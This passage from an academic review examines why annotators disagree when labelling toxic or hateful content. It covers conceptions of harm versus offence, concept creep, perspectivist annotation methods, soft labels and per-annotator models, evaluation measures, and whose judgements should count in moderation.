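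Other questions mix harm with offence. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) defines offensive content as causing harm, insult or discomfort, and one of its examples merely accuses someone of lying. *Ruddit* (2021), a study of Reddit comments, told annotators that offensive language includes comments that are intentionally harmful or damage a person's "self-concept", but also comments that show anger.

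| Study | What raters judge | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* | Whether a text is aggressive and explicitly targets others | Aggression |
| Goyal and colleagues, "toxic" | Whether a comment is rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave | Rudeness and one of its effects |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Whether a tweet attacks a protected group, as the platform's policy defines this | Rule-breaking |
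| *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* | Whether a tweet causes harm, insult or discomfort | Harm and offence together |
| Rastogi and colleagues | How harmful the rater finds an image | Harm, left undefined |
| Aroyo and colleagues, harm questions | Whether a conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm | Harm |

The harm questions in the last row come closest to Feinberg's definition, although they don't ask whether anybody is wronged. They are only one part of the DICES questionnaire, and the larger DICES set also has an overall question, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces. The overall question lists violence, unsafe advice, slurs, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, then asks whether the chatbot's reply seems unsafe for any reason. Because DICES keeps the answers to the separate questions, researchers could compare groups on the harm questions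 alone, which would be a better test of whether the groups disagree about harm than comparing their overall verdicts.

Questions about hate also vary. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), definitions of hate speech usually focus on the speaker's intention, the content, or the effect on the victim. Only the last is directly about harm. *HSD Shared Task in VLSP Campaign 2019* (2020), a Vietnamese project, requires a clear intention to incite harm or promote hatred, whether or not anyone suffers. *xList-Hate* (2026) includes an item on whether reasonable members of the targeted group would be likely to feel attacked, threatened or demeaned, which on Feinberg's account could be offence rather than harm. Conversely, *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, separates hate from violence, so a threat to kill a neighbour need not count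 as hate speech.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) gives some idea of how much such mixtures matter. Raters scored how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" a post seemed to them and how much so it could seem to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Raters also scored how racist the post was. The correlation between offensiveness and racism was 0.80 for anti-Black posts but only 0.31 for vulgar ones, which means the two ratings shared about 64 per cent of their variance for anti-Black posts and about 10 per cent for vulgar ones. Part of this gap may arise because few vulgar posts are racist, since a correlation tends to be lower when one of the ratings varies little. Even so, ratings of how offensive a vulgar post is evidently depend mostly on something other than racism.

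Groups differ about more than rudeness. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the rater pools differed most over "threat", a label for language that is threatening or encourages violence or harm, including self-harm. Threats are rare, so the absolute gap is probably small. If the control pool saw a threat in 2 per cent of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 2.8 per cent.

Raters also disagree when asked directly about harm. Rastogi and colleagues report an overall reliability of only 0.24 for their harm ratings of images, though they had deliberately chosen images that divided people. Their analysis of group cohesion also used the higher of a rater's own harm score and the score the rater expected from others. Someone who finds an image harmless but expects others to object therefore counts the same as someone who personally finds it harmful.

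### Four hard cases

The differences between these questions matter most for texts that are harmful or rude but not both. The table applies three standards to four invented cases.

| Text | Rude and likely to drive people away? | Attacks a protected group? | Wrongfully sets back an interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite claim that women need men's protection | Not obviously rude | Disputed | Perhaps, if it helps to keep women out of some jobs |
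| A crude insult shared as a joke between friends | Rude, but neither friend leaves | No | No |
| A gay man's affectionate use of an anti-gay slur | Some onlookers may think so | No | Usually not |
| Calm advice to replace insulin with herbal tea | No | No | Yes, if a patient follows it |

Even Feinberg's definition leaves room for rival conceptions of harm, as the polite stereotype shows. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), subtle hate speech can do as much damage as explicit hate speech, but often goes undetected because it contains no slurs. The damage may also come from thousands of similar remarks rather than from any one of them. *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (Simpson, 2013) examines accounts on which hate speech helps sustain social structures that lower a group's status. Two raters could agree that a remark contributes slightly to such a structure and still disagree about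 whether that contribution is itself a harm.

For the joke and the reclaimed slur, context matters more than wording. The friend who hears the insult has accepted that kind of humour, so nobody is wronged, but an annotator who sees only the text cannot know this. Mill made a similar point when he argued that people should be free to print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to shout it at an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, so they often lacked the information they needed to judge harm.

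The medical advice would not count as toxic or hateful under any of the tests in the table. People's agreement or disagreement about rude comments therefore doesn't show whether they share a conception of harm.

### The argument that annotators disagree about offence, not hate

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that researchers misread annotator disagreement because they treat hate and offence as the same thing. The paper is mainly about "isms" such as sexism and racism, which it defines as prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on a personal characteristic. Its argument runs as follows:

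1. Offence is an individual reaction that depends on what matters to a person. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag.
2. Isms rest on stereotypes that people in a society share. Individuals may reject a stereotype, but they usually know about it, so researchers can catalogue a culture's stereotypes.
3. Whether a statement expresses such a stereotype therefore has a true answer, given the culture and period in which someone makes it. How a reader feels about the statement does not change the answer.
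4. So a statement can be hateful without offending a particular reader, and can offend a reader without being hateful.
5. When annotators give different labels for hate, they are showing how much the statement offends them. Their labels do not express rival truths about hate.

The first four steps support the paper's practical advice to label hate and offence separately. The last step doesn't follow, because annotators could also disagree about which stereotype a statement expresses. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves say that annotators also disagree because some lack the experience to recognise an ism and others recognise it but ignore it for political reasons. These are not differences in offence, though they don't involve rival conceptions of hate either.

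In the Twitter study, trained native speakers had separate categories for hate and for offensive language that does not target a protected group. Their agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.50. This suggests that conflating hate with offence does not cause most disagreement, but the test is imperfect because the annotators had to choose one category per tweet. Cercas Curry and colleagues regard hate and offence as independent, so they would want two separate answers about each tweet.

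One reply to the argument is that norms differ between societies. Britain's Public Order Act 1986 originally covered insulting signs displayed where they were likely to cause alarm or distress. Australia's Racial Discrimination Act covers public acts that are reasonably likely to offend people because of their race. Yet American law protected Nazis who wanted to march through Skokie, a largely Jewish community in Illinois. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* uses these cases to show how far the United States differs from other democracies. Laws are only a rough guide to social norms, but these laws show that societies set different limits on offensive expression.

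Cercas Curry and colleagues can accept this, because their third step judges a statement by the culture it was made in. On their view, a rater in Ghana who misjudges an American comment has misunderstood American norms. But this answer works only if Americans share one set of norms. A devout congregation and an LGBTQ+ community centre in the same town may have different norms about the parade comment, and the argument does not determine which is the relevant society.

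People within the same society also disagree about what counts as hate. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that norms are unclear in borderline cases, which researchers often study, and that norms change over time. Even specialists' definitions conflict. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares the definitions behind four datasets. One requires the target to be a vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against group, while another covers hostility towards any group with actual or perceived innate characteristics. An insult to white people or men could be hate speech under the broader definition but not the narrower one. Two annotators who disagree about such an insult may therefore hold different conceptions of hate, regardless of how offended each feels.

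Recognising a stereotype does not settle whether it is harmful. Cercas Curry and colleagues count "women need to be protected" as a benevolent ism because it implies that women are inferior. A devout rater might recognise the same generalisation but regard it as a mark of respect. The rater and the researchers could agree about the statement's content and how common the belief is, yet disagree about whether it wrongs women. Cercas Curry and colleagues also say that some isms remain socially acceptable. If so, prevailing opinion alone cannot determine which generalisations are isms, and people need a further standard, which they may dispute.

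The argument shows that disagreement over a vague question about offence is poor evidence of rival conceptions of hate or harm, but people may still hold such conceptions when they understand the question and agree on what a statement means.

### Measuring how broadly people use harm concepts

Psychologists have studied people's concepts of harm more directly. Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts such as abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* illustrates it with bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It later expanded horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning or online abuse, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as single or unintentional acts. Vertical expansion resembles lowering the threshold for applying a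 label, while horizontal expansion is closer to a change of conception because it changes what kinds of thing can qualify.

If concepts of harm are expanding, some people have probably adopted the broader versions while others have not. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) presents a questionnaire designed to measure such differences. It describes 40 situations, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and respondents rate how far they agree that each situation is an example of its concept on a six-point scale. In one, a saleswoman has asked her colleagues to stop playing practical jokes on her, but they sometimes still do. In another, a woman clutches her purse without realising it when two African American men approach.

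People who had a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of the other three. Cronbach's alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha and measures how consistently a questionnaire's items rank people, was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the whole scale. But a long questionnaire can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. Here the average correlation between two items was at most 0.19, so someone's judgement of the practical jokes only weakly predicts their judgement of the purse.

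McGrath and Haslam then found that, among 301 Americans, people with broader concepts tended to be more politically liberal (a correlation of 0.40) and more concerned about harm as a moral foundation (0.44). Among 339 Australian psychology students, the correlation with liberalism was only 0.16. Women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both samples, by 0.18 and 0.27 of a point. Age made no significant difference among the Americans, although the researchers had predicted that older people would have narrower concepts. They suggest that older people who do paid online tasks may be unusual for their generation.

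Liberals gave lower harm ratings in the PLURIHARMS study of requests to an AI system, so these results do not mean that liberals see more harm in everything. The two findings may differ because prejudice and trauma are prominent liberal concerns, whereas the PLURIHARMS requests covered matters such as self-harm and crimes against children. If the same people showed both patterns, that would be good evidence of different conceptions of harm, because a generally lower threshold for seeing harm would raise liberals' ratings on both tasks.

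The scale has clear advantages over toxicity labels as evidence about conceptions of harm. Respondents judge whether a case falls under a harm-related concept, and rudeness alone never qualifies. Everyone reads the same short description, which leaves less room for different guesses about the context. With 40 answers per person, random slips also affect the results less.

People can agree that something is an example of prejudice without judging it harmful. Someone might see prejudice in the clutched purse but think it did no harm, perhaps because the men didn't notice. Trauma and mental disorder often have no perpetrator, so many cases of them are not harms in Feinberg's sense. A habit of agreeing with statements could also raise scores, because a higher score always means more agreement. McGrath and Haslam checked for a general tendency towards broad categories by asking questions such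 as whether chess is a sport. That tendency did not explain the American results, but the questions had yes-or-no answers and would not detect a preference for high numbers on a six-point scale.

The scale is therefore better than content labels at showing that people differ over harm-related concepts, but no better at showing that they hold *rival* conceptions. Its total score records how many cases people accept and how firmly, not which ones. People with the same score might accept different cases, and people with different scores might still rank all the cases in the same order. *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* describes later scales that measure vertical and horizontal breadth separately, but only for mental disorder. Giving similar scales for prejudice and bullying to people who also label online comments could show how far their labels reflect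 different thresholds rather than different ideas of what can be harmful.

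## The perspectivist approach of keeping disagreement in the data

To tell whether two annotators hold rival conceptions of harm, or differ only in threshold or in their views on manners, a researcher has to know which labels each of them gave. Perspectivism keeps this information, which a majority vote discards. Its supporters usually also claim that models work better when they learn from disagreement and that many texts have no single correct label, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

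### From crowd truth to perspectivism

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) were early critics of the idea that every item has one true label. They describe seven "myths" about annotation and trace most of them to an outdated ideal of truth. They propose replacing that ideal with "crowd truth", in which many people label the same sentence and the spread of their labels represents the range of reasonable interpretations.

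Aroyo and Welty base this method on the claim that truth outside mathematics is relative and most closely related to agreement. The method doesn't need such a strong claim. The claim is also awkward for judgements of harm, because if truth depends on agreement, it is hard to see how a crowd could be wrong when everyone in it judges a racist joke harmless.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) called the approach data perspectivism and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, researchers gather several opinions on each item but may still settle on one label, for example by having experts discuss the item and agree on a summary. In the strong form, researchers keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

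Basile and colleagues list the qualified majority among the weakly perspectivist methods. At least 12 raters label each item, and researchers discard any item without a statistically significant majority. With 12 raters, ten would have to agree at the conventional 5 per cent level, so researchers would almost always discard a comment that splits people 60 to 40. The dataset would be weakly perspectivist but contain very little evidence of rival conceptions of harm.

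In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of 37 publications, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) define the weak form more narrowly, as collecting and analysing each annotator's labels. They distinguish perspectivism from "learning from disagreement", which uses differing labels to build a better classifier and typically tests it against aggregated labels. They place perspectivist annotation under Röttger and colleagues' descriptive paradigm, in which annotators give their own views.

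### Better models, different people and no correct label

The practical claim is that models improve when they learn from disagreement. This could be true even if all raters had the same standard. If they agreed about what is toxic but made more mistakes on difficult comments, their labels would split more often on those comments, and a model could learn to be less confident about them.

Modelling disagreement can also improve results in tasks that have little to do with values. Fornaciari and colleagues had a model predict the spread of annotators' labels as a side task. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that this improved results even for labelling parts of speech, where disagreement about whether a word is an adverb is unlikely to come from different moral outlooks.

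Stable individual differences in earlier studies support the descriptive claim that people differ for reasons beyond slips and misunderstandings. The descriptive claim doesn't establish the philosophical claim that no single label is correct. Basile and colleagues cite pathologists whose agreement on ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25 on the kappa scale. Some of them may be consistently stricter than others, but how a tumour develops doesn't depend on who looks at the slide. Basile and colleagues also cite work in which models classified medical images more accurately after learning both the consensus and each rater's labels. The disagreement was useful even though each patient presumably either had the condition or did not.

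Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and called the usual idea of ground truth a fallacy because it treats disagreement as technical noise. But a disagreement can be meaningful even when one side is right. To show that the parade comment has no correct label, someone would have to argue that Ana's and Ben's standards are both reasonable and that there is no further reason to prefer one. Even if that argument succeeded, classifiers might not improve, because a model may have too few labels from each person to learn their standards.

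### Learning from one comment with five labels

Suppose that Ana, Cara and Dev call the parade comment toxic, while Ben and Eli do not. A majority vote produces the label "toxic". A soft label records 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". To train a classifier on it, researchers typically minimise the cross-entropy, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to "toxic":

loss = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

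The loss is 0.98 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 when *p* is 0.6. With the majority label, the loss would be −ln *p*, which falls from 0.51 when *p* is 0.6 to 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the classifier towards certainty about a comment that annotators disagreed about.

Researchers can get the same result with ordinary software by entering five copies of the comment, three labelled toxic and two labelled not toxic. The total loss is then five times the soft-label loss, so the same *p* minimises both. Basile and colleagues describe this copying as the easiest strong method, but their table of methods lists it as weak.

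A soft label does not record who disagreed. Suppose a second comment mocks churchgoers, and Ben, Dev and Eli call it toxic while Ana and Cara do not. Its soft label is also 0.6. But Ana flags only the first comment and Ben flags only the second, and a difference in threshold alone cannot explain that. Soft labels omit this evidence, so a classifier trained on them cannot use it.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran preserve it by giving each annotator a separate output:

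1. A language model called BERT turns the comment into a list of 768 numbers. This part, the encoder, is common to all annotators.
2. A separate final layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label.
3. During training, the loss counts only the annotators who actually labelled the comment.
4. To label a new comment, the model predicts everyone's label and takes a majority vote.

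One advantage of this design is that its separate outputs can learn each annotator's consistent pattern. Majority votes may be inconsistent even when no annotator has contradicted themselves, because different panels may see two posts containing the same phrase and label one hateful and the other not.

Davani and colleagues tested the design on hate speech from the social network Gab and on six emotions in Reddit posts. It matched or outperformed training on majority labels in all seven tasks. The spread among its outputs also predicted annotators' disagreement better than standard estimates of model uncertainty did. This could help moderators decide which posts to review themselves.

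However, the final vote discards much of what the model has learned, as averaging did in the HateXplain experiment. Two firm camps and five undecided people can end up with the same score. The average is 0.6 if the model gives probabilities of 0.9 for Ana, Cara and Dev and 0.15 for Ben and Eli, and it is also 0.6 if the model gives 0.6 for all five.

Separate layers also need many labels from each person. The 18 Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, whereas many crowdsourced datasets have thousands of annotators with a few dozen labels each. Annotator embeddings need fewer labels per person because all annotators share the same layers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person, and the model combines it with the numbers for the comment.

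*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) defines two kinds. The model learns an *annotator* embedding for each person during training. It calculates an *annotation* embedding by averaging the lists of numbers that stand for the labels the person gave to other texts. If Ana labelled 19 other comments and called 12 of them toxic, the calculation is:

Ana's annotation embedding = (12 × "toxic" + 7 × "not toxic") ÷ 19

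The average excludes Ana's label for the comment in question because including it would reveal the answer. It depends only on how often Ana flags comments, not on which ones she flags, so it can represent her strictness but not a distinctive conception of harm. The learned annotator embedding can in principle represent both.

Researchers can also model groups of annotators. Some train a classifier for each demographic group, while *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and gives each cluster its own output. This method did better than majority labels and one model per annotator, and it took less computation. But it still combines the clusters' outputs into a single label.

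### Evaluation without one true label

Researchers can compare a model's predictions with the majority label, with the share of annotators who chose each label, or with each annotator's own label. These measures can rank the same models differently. The table shows scores for three imaginary models on the parade comment, which Ana, Cara and Dev flagged. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for "toxic" and "not toxic", so 0 is a perfect match.

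| Model | Predicts a flag from | Majority label | Distance from actual shares | Individual labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | Correct | 0.8 | 2 of 5 |
| B | Ana and Cara | Wrong | 0.4 | 1 of 5 |
| C | Ana, Ben and Eli | Correct | 0 | 4 of 5 |

Model A predicts the majority label better than model B but does worse on the other two measures. Model C predicts the shares perfectly but gets only Ana's label right. If these patterns recurred across a test set, model C would be the best choice for estimating how divisive comments are and the worst for studying what any particular person regards as harmful.

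Cross-entropy works well for training but is harder to interpret as a test score. For the parade comment, where the true share is 0.6, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 rather than 0. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from the true share, but they score 0.98 and 0.87. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) dropped cross-entropy for this kind of reason when they organised the third Learning with Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. For yes-or-no labels, they used the distance in the table and the error rate for individual annotators.

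Another choice is whether the people in the test also appear in the training data. In the 2025 competition, they all did. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the annotators whose labels train a model from the users whose labels test it, since real systems serve people who have never provided labels. In some versions of the test, the model first receives a few labels from each user. The framework also averages scores by person so that a few prolific annotators can't dominate the result.

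### How well models predict individual annotators

The 2025 competition had no dataset on harmful content. Its closest task was detecting irony, for which 506 people labelled replies on social media in nine languages. Always choosing the more common answer got 31.6 per cent of individual labels wrong. The winning system got 28.9 per cent wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Teams were more successful at predicting the share of annotators who chose each label, where the winner reduced the average distance between predicted and actual shares from 0.518 to 0.422.

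Some systems did much better on two datasets, one about logic and one about paraphrase, in which the same four people labelled every item. On the logic task, the best system reduced the error from 0.345 to 0.124. But the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the labels they are meant to justify.

Leonardelli and colleagues report that the overall winner relied heavily on examples of each annotator's past labels and gained almost nothing from demographic details. This fits the earlier evidence that a person's own ratings are more informative than their group membership. Another team's smaller model benefited from nationality and ethnicity, so the usefulness of demographic details may depend on the model.

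Predicting the labels of new users is even harder. The table shows F1 scores from PERSEVAL for a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, on texts not used in its training.

| Dataset | Text only | With users' traits | With a few labels from each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (EPIC) | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Abuse in tweets about Brexit | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.512 |
| Hate speech (MHS) | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
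| Offensive tweets (MD-Agreement) | 0.665 | not available | 0.665 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.434 |

Only DICES shows a clear benefit, and careless raters may explain it. Lo and colleagues used labels from all 123 raters, including the 19 careless ones, and someone who gives every conversation the same label is very easy to predict from a few examples.

Lo and colleagues also prompted two larger language models to answer as a person with a given trait. When the prompt described the user, the score of one of the models, Llama, fell from 0.529 to 0.484 on irony and from 0.593 to 0.515 on hate speech. These drops contradict their claim that demographic information is consistently helpful.

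### Whether soft labels produce better classifiers

*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) seems to strongly support the practical claim. It compares classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on soft labels across four subjective tasks. On the Gab hate speech data, soft labels raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 48.6 to 72.3. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "hateful" and "not hateful", so a classifier that ignores the rare label scores badly.

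The baseline was weak, however. A classifier that labelled every post "not hateful" would have an accuracy of 91.49 per cent and a macro-F1 of 47.8. One of the two classifiers trained on majority labels got almost exactly these scores, and the other barely improved on them. The experiment therefore shows that soft labels can work where training on majority labels fails, but not that they outperform a well-trained majority-label classifier. On abusive messages to chatbots, where training RoBERTa on majority labels did work, soft labels lowered macro-F1 from 61.2 to 49.0.

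The classifiers trained on soft labels also came closer to the actual spread of opinion on every task, as they were trained to do. But Muscato and colleagues excluded texts without a majority label, so the test left out some of the most divisive ones. They also derive soft labels with the softmax function, which exaggerates a three-to-two majority by converting it to 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

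*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes an earlier competition on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks. More recent results from prompting are less clear-cut. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four language models instructions and sometimes examples, without further training. They asked the models for a single label, a list of individual annotators' labels, or a probability for each label, and measured how close each model came to the actual spread of opinion.

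| Dataset | Language | Best format without examples | Best format with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | English | Single label | Single label |
| Offensive tweets | English | Single label | Single label |
| Abuse of chatbots | English | Single label | Single label |
| Sexism | Arabic | Probabilities | Probabilities |
| Irony | Italian | Probabilities | Individual labels |

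When a model gave a single label, the researchers used the probability it had assigned to that label as its estimate of the spread of annotators' labels. The success of single labels in English therefore shows that these internal probabilities were more accurate than the ones the models wrote out, not that a majority verdict represented disagreement best. The comparison between languages also can't separate language from subject matter, because the Arabic data are about sexism, the Italian data are about irony, and no English dataset covers either.

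Muscato and colleagues suggest that single labels suit datasets with more agreement. The offensive English tweets are an exception, since their annotators were unanimous on only 42 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent of the Arabic tweets. But five people labelled each English tweet, while only three labelled each Arabic one. If 86.5 per cent of raters would give a text the same label, three raters will be unanimous about 65 per cent of the time and five raters only 48 per cent. The two datasets may therefore differ less in agreement than they appear to.

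The Arabic and Italian results are also weak in themselves. The best cross-entropy scores there were between 0.73 and 1.07, worse than the 0.69 a model would score by answering 50 per cent for every text, if the paper uses natural logarithms as is usual. On the Arabic data, the best model that wrote out probabilities matched the majority label only 51 per cent of the time. Asking for probabilities may have led the models to hedge, which worsens the score only slightly when people are divided.

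### Criticisms and replies

Fleisig and colleagues welcome the shift to perspectivism but argue that much of the work still depends on assumptions it was supposed to replace. For example, researchers still test models against majority labels, as with the HateXplain classifier that got no credit for predicting dissenters' labels. Fleisig and colleagues think the deeper cause is that most models still give a single answer, and researchers can measure its quality only by how closely it matches the majority label.

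PERSEVAL and the 2025 competition partly answer this criticism by scoring predictions of individual labels. But a moderator must still remove the parade comment or leave it up, and no measure of predictive accuracy can determine which is right. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz propose automating fewer of these decisions in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024). Their model predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it, and moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers human review. This is a sensible use of disagreement, but the reviewer must still decide whether to remove the comment.

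Keeping everyone's labels also makes it harder to remove bad ones. The traditional check compares each annotator's labels with the others', which would remove dissenters along with careless workers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether each annotator's own labels are consistent, or including a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree. Careless raters from DICES remained in PERSEVAL, which shows why such checks matter.

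Perspectivists also rarely say how much disagreement is acceptable. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Nobody has drawn a comparable line for toxicity. If researchers don't set one, the limits depend on who happened to be in the annotator pool, and people who think the result unfair have no stated rule to challenge.

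A related complaint is that researchers avoid deciding whose views a model should represent and whether all views should have equal weight. Some methods leave this choice to the developer. Jury learning, for example, predicts the votes of whichever mix of annotators the developer chooses. This part of the 2024 criticism still applies, since Xu and Jurgens found in 2026 that fairness evaluations in this field still mostly report differences between groups without saying what would count as fair.

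Ana's filter could hide the parade comment while Ben's displayed it, but Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces the problem with the question of when to personalise, because a personalised system could also show people misinformation they already believe. Hiding the comment would spare Ana the offence, but if the harm lies in lowering gay people's standing among their neighbours, as Waldron's account of hate speech suggests, her filter would not prevent it.

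Fleisig and colleagues also worry that collecting more labels from minorities burdens them with work and threatens their privacy. If past labels predict a person's judgements better than demographic details do, as the winners of the 2025 competition found, researchers may not need to collect as much sensitive information. They would still need people from those minorities to read and label abusive posts.

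Lo and colleagues warn against modelling every perspective, with white supremacists as their example. White supremacists' view of hate speech might be informative, but a moderation system trained on their labels would hurt the people they target. PERSEVAL would not detect this problem by itself, because a model that predicted those annotators' labels perfectly would get a perfect score.

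## Whose judgements of harm should count

Lo and colleagues' warning about white supremacists leads to the fifth step in the argument for rival conceptions of harm. A standard can deserve no influence over a moderation system even if people hold it sincerely and apply it consistently. The four main views about whose judgements should have influence can give different results for the same labels. In the earlier example, Ben and Eli were the only two of five raters who did not flag the parade comment. Suppose that Eli is the only gay person among the five, and that Ben dislikes gay people.

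| Position | Result for the parade comment |
|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | Toxic, by three votes to two |
| Give priority to the people targeted | Not toxic, because Eli did not flag it |
| Defer to experts or adopted rules | Depends on whether the rules treat "you people" as a reference to a group |
| Exclude prejudiced or ignorant judgements | Toxic, by three votes to one without Ben |

### Equal votes and equal protection

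If every annotator's label counts equally, nobody has to decide beforehand whose moral views are sound. A developer who gives some labels more weight needs a reason, and people who reject that reason can fairly complain that the classifier enforces someone else's values.

Giving everyone an equal vote can still protect some groups more than others. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated moderation using Kumar and colleagues' survey, whose raters also said whether each comment should stay up. They drew teams of 20 moderators from the raters. If anyone on a team had rated a comment, one of the members who had rated it, chosen at random, decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then calculated the percentage by which the removals lowered each group's average toxicity rating. A fall from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, would be a 20 per cent reduction in toxicity for that group.

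When the teams mirrored the US population, the reduction was 17.5 per cent for women and 14.9 per cent for men. Across four realistic kinds of team, Black people had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 per cent. The reduction for lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) people was between 9.3 and 11.4 per cent, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for everyone else. The two groups had equal reductions only when LGB people made up about 40 per cent of the moderators.

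The simulation may exaggerate how much moderators protect their own group. Each comment has only about five ratings, so when an LGB moderator removes a comment, that moderator's own toxicity rating may be the only one from an LGB person. The shortage of ratings is probably not the whole explanation, because similar gaps appeared when several moderators voted on each comment and a model supplied the missing votes. Being outnumbered probably isn't the whole explanation either, because Hispanic people are also a minority, yet a representative team reduced toxicity for them by 26.6 per cent.

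Those who favour counting every annotator's judgement equally can reply that equal votes never guarantee equal results. This reply is weaker when the same group keeps losing, and weaker still when some of the votes against that group come from people who dislike it.

### Racist beliefs and ratings of racist posts

Maarten Sap and colleagues examined votes of this kind in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five merely contained swear words. The writer of one hostile post asked why there is no white history month. The raters also answered questions about their beliefs, including those on the Modern Racism Scale, such as whether minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. The table shows how strongly some of the answers correlated with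 ratings of the hostile posts.

| Belief or attitude | Rating the posts as offensive | Rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| People should be free to say offensive things | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

In the first study, raters with more racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so beliefs and ratings shared about a quarter of their variance. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and those with racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. People with such beliefs were also more likely to call posts in African American English racist, but in the first study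 that correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1 per cent of shared variance.

Part of the main correlation may reflect agreement with the posts. In one post, the writer complains of being denied government benefits just for being white, and the scale includes the claim that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Someone who accepts both claims may find the post unobjectionable without having considered whether it harms anyone.

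Even so, these raters are the hardest case for counting all labels equally. Their labels do well on the earlier steps, because they follow a stable outlook rather than chance and may reflect a different standard of harm. People with racist beliefs tended to deny that offensive language harms minorities (a correlation of −0.71). But if their labels count equally, posts that attack Black people will look less toxic because some raters think badly of Black people.

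Valuing free speech, by contrast, is no reason to disregard a person's judgement of harm, because someone can think a post does serious harm and still oppose removing it. But the two attitudes are hard to separate in practice, because people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.57).

### What exclusion assumes

The argument for excluding prejudiced raters resembles the one for excluding careless raters. If Ben rated the parade comment acceptable because he dislikes gay people, his label reflects his feelings about them rather than the comment's effect on them. Courts dismiss biased jurors for a similar reason.

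However, it is hard to identify prejudice without already having a view about harm, whereas anyone can check whether a careless rater gave every comment the same answer. The Modern Racism Scale treats certain political opinions as signs of racism, and scores on it correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics. Excluding high scorers would therefore remove many conservatives, whose judgements also differ on other subjects, such as the swear words, which they found more offensive than liberals did.

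Sap and colleagues note that some researchers have deliberately chosen annotators with liberal views. A classifier trained on those annotators' labels may work well, but if its outputs fit the researchers' conception of harm, that is no evidence for the conception, because the researchers relied on that conception when they chose the annotators.

Philosophers call a similar problem peer disagreement. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Vavova (2014) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill and calculate shares of $43 and $49. They have been right equally often in the past, which makes them epistemic peers, meaning that each should consider the other equally likely to be right when they disagree. On the conciliatory view that Vavova defends, both should become less confident. The friend who calculated $43 cannot argue that the other must be wrong because $43 is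 correct, since a principle called Independence requires them to assess each other's reliability without relying on the disputed belief or the reasoning behind it.

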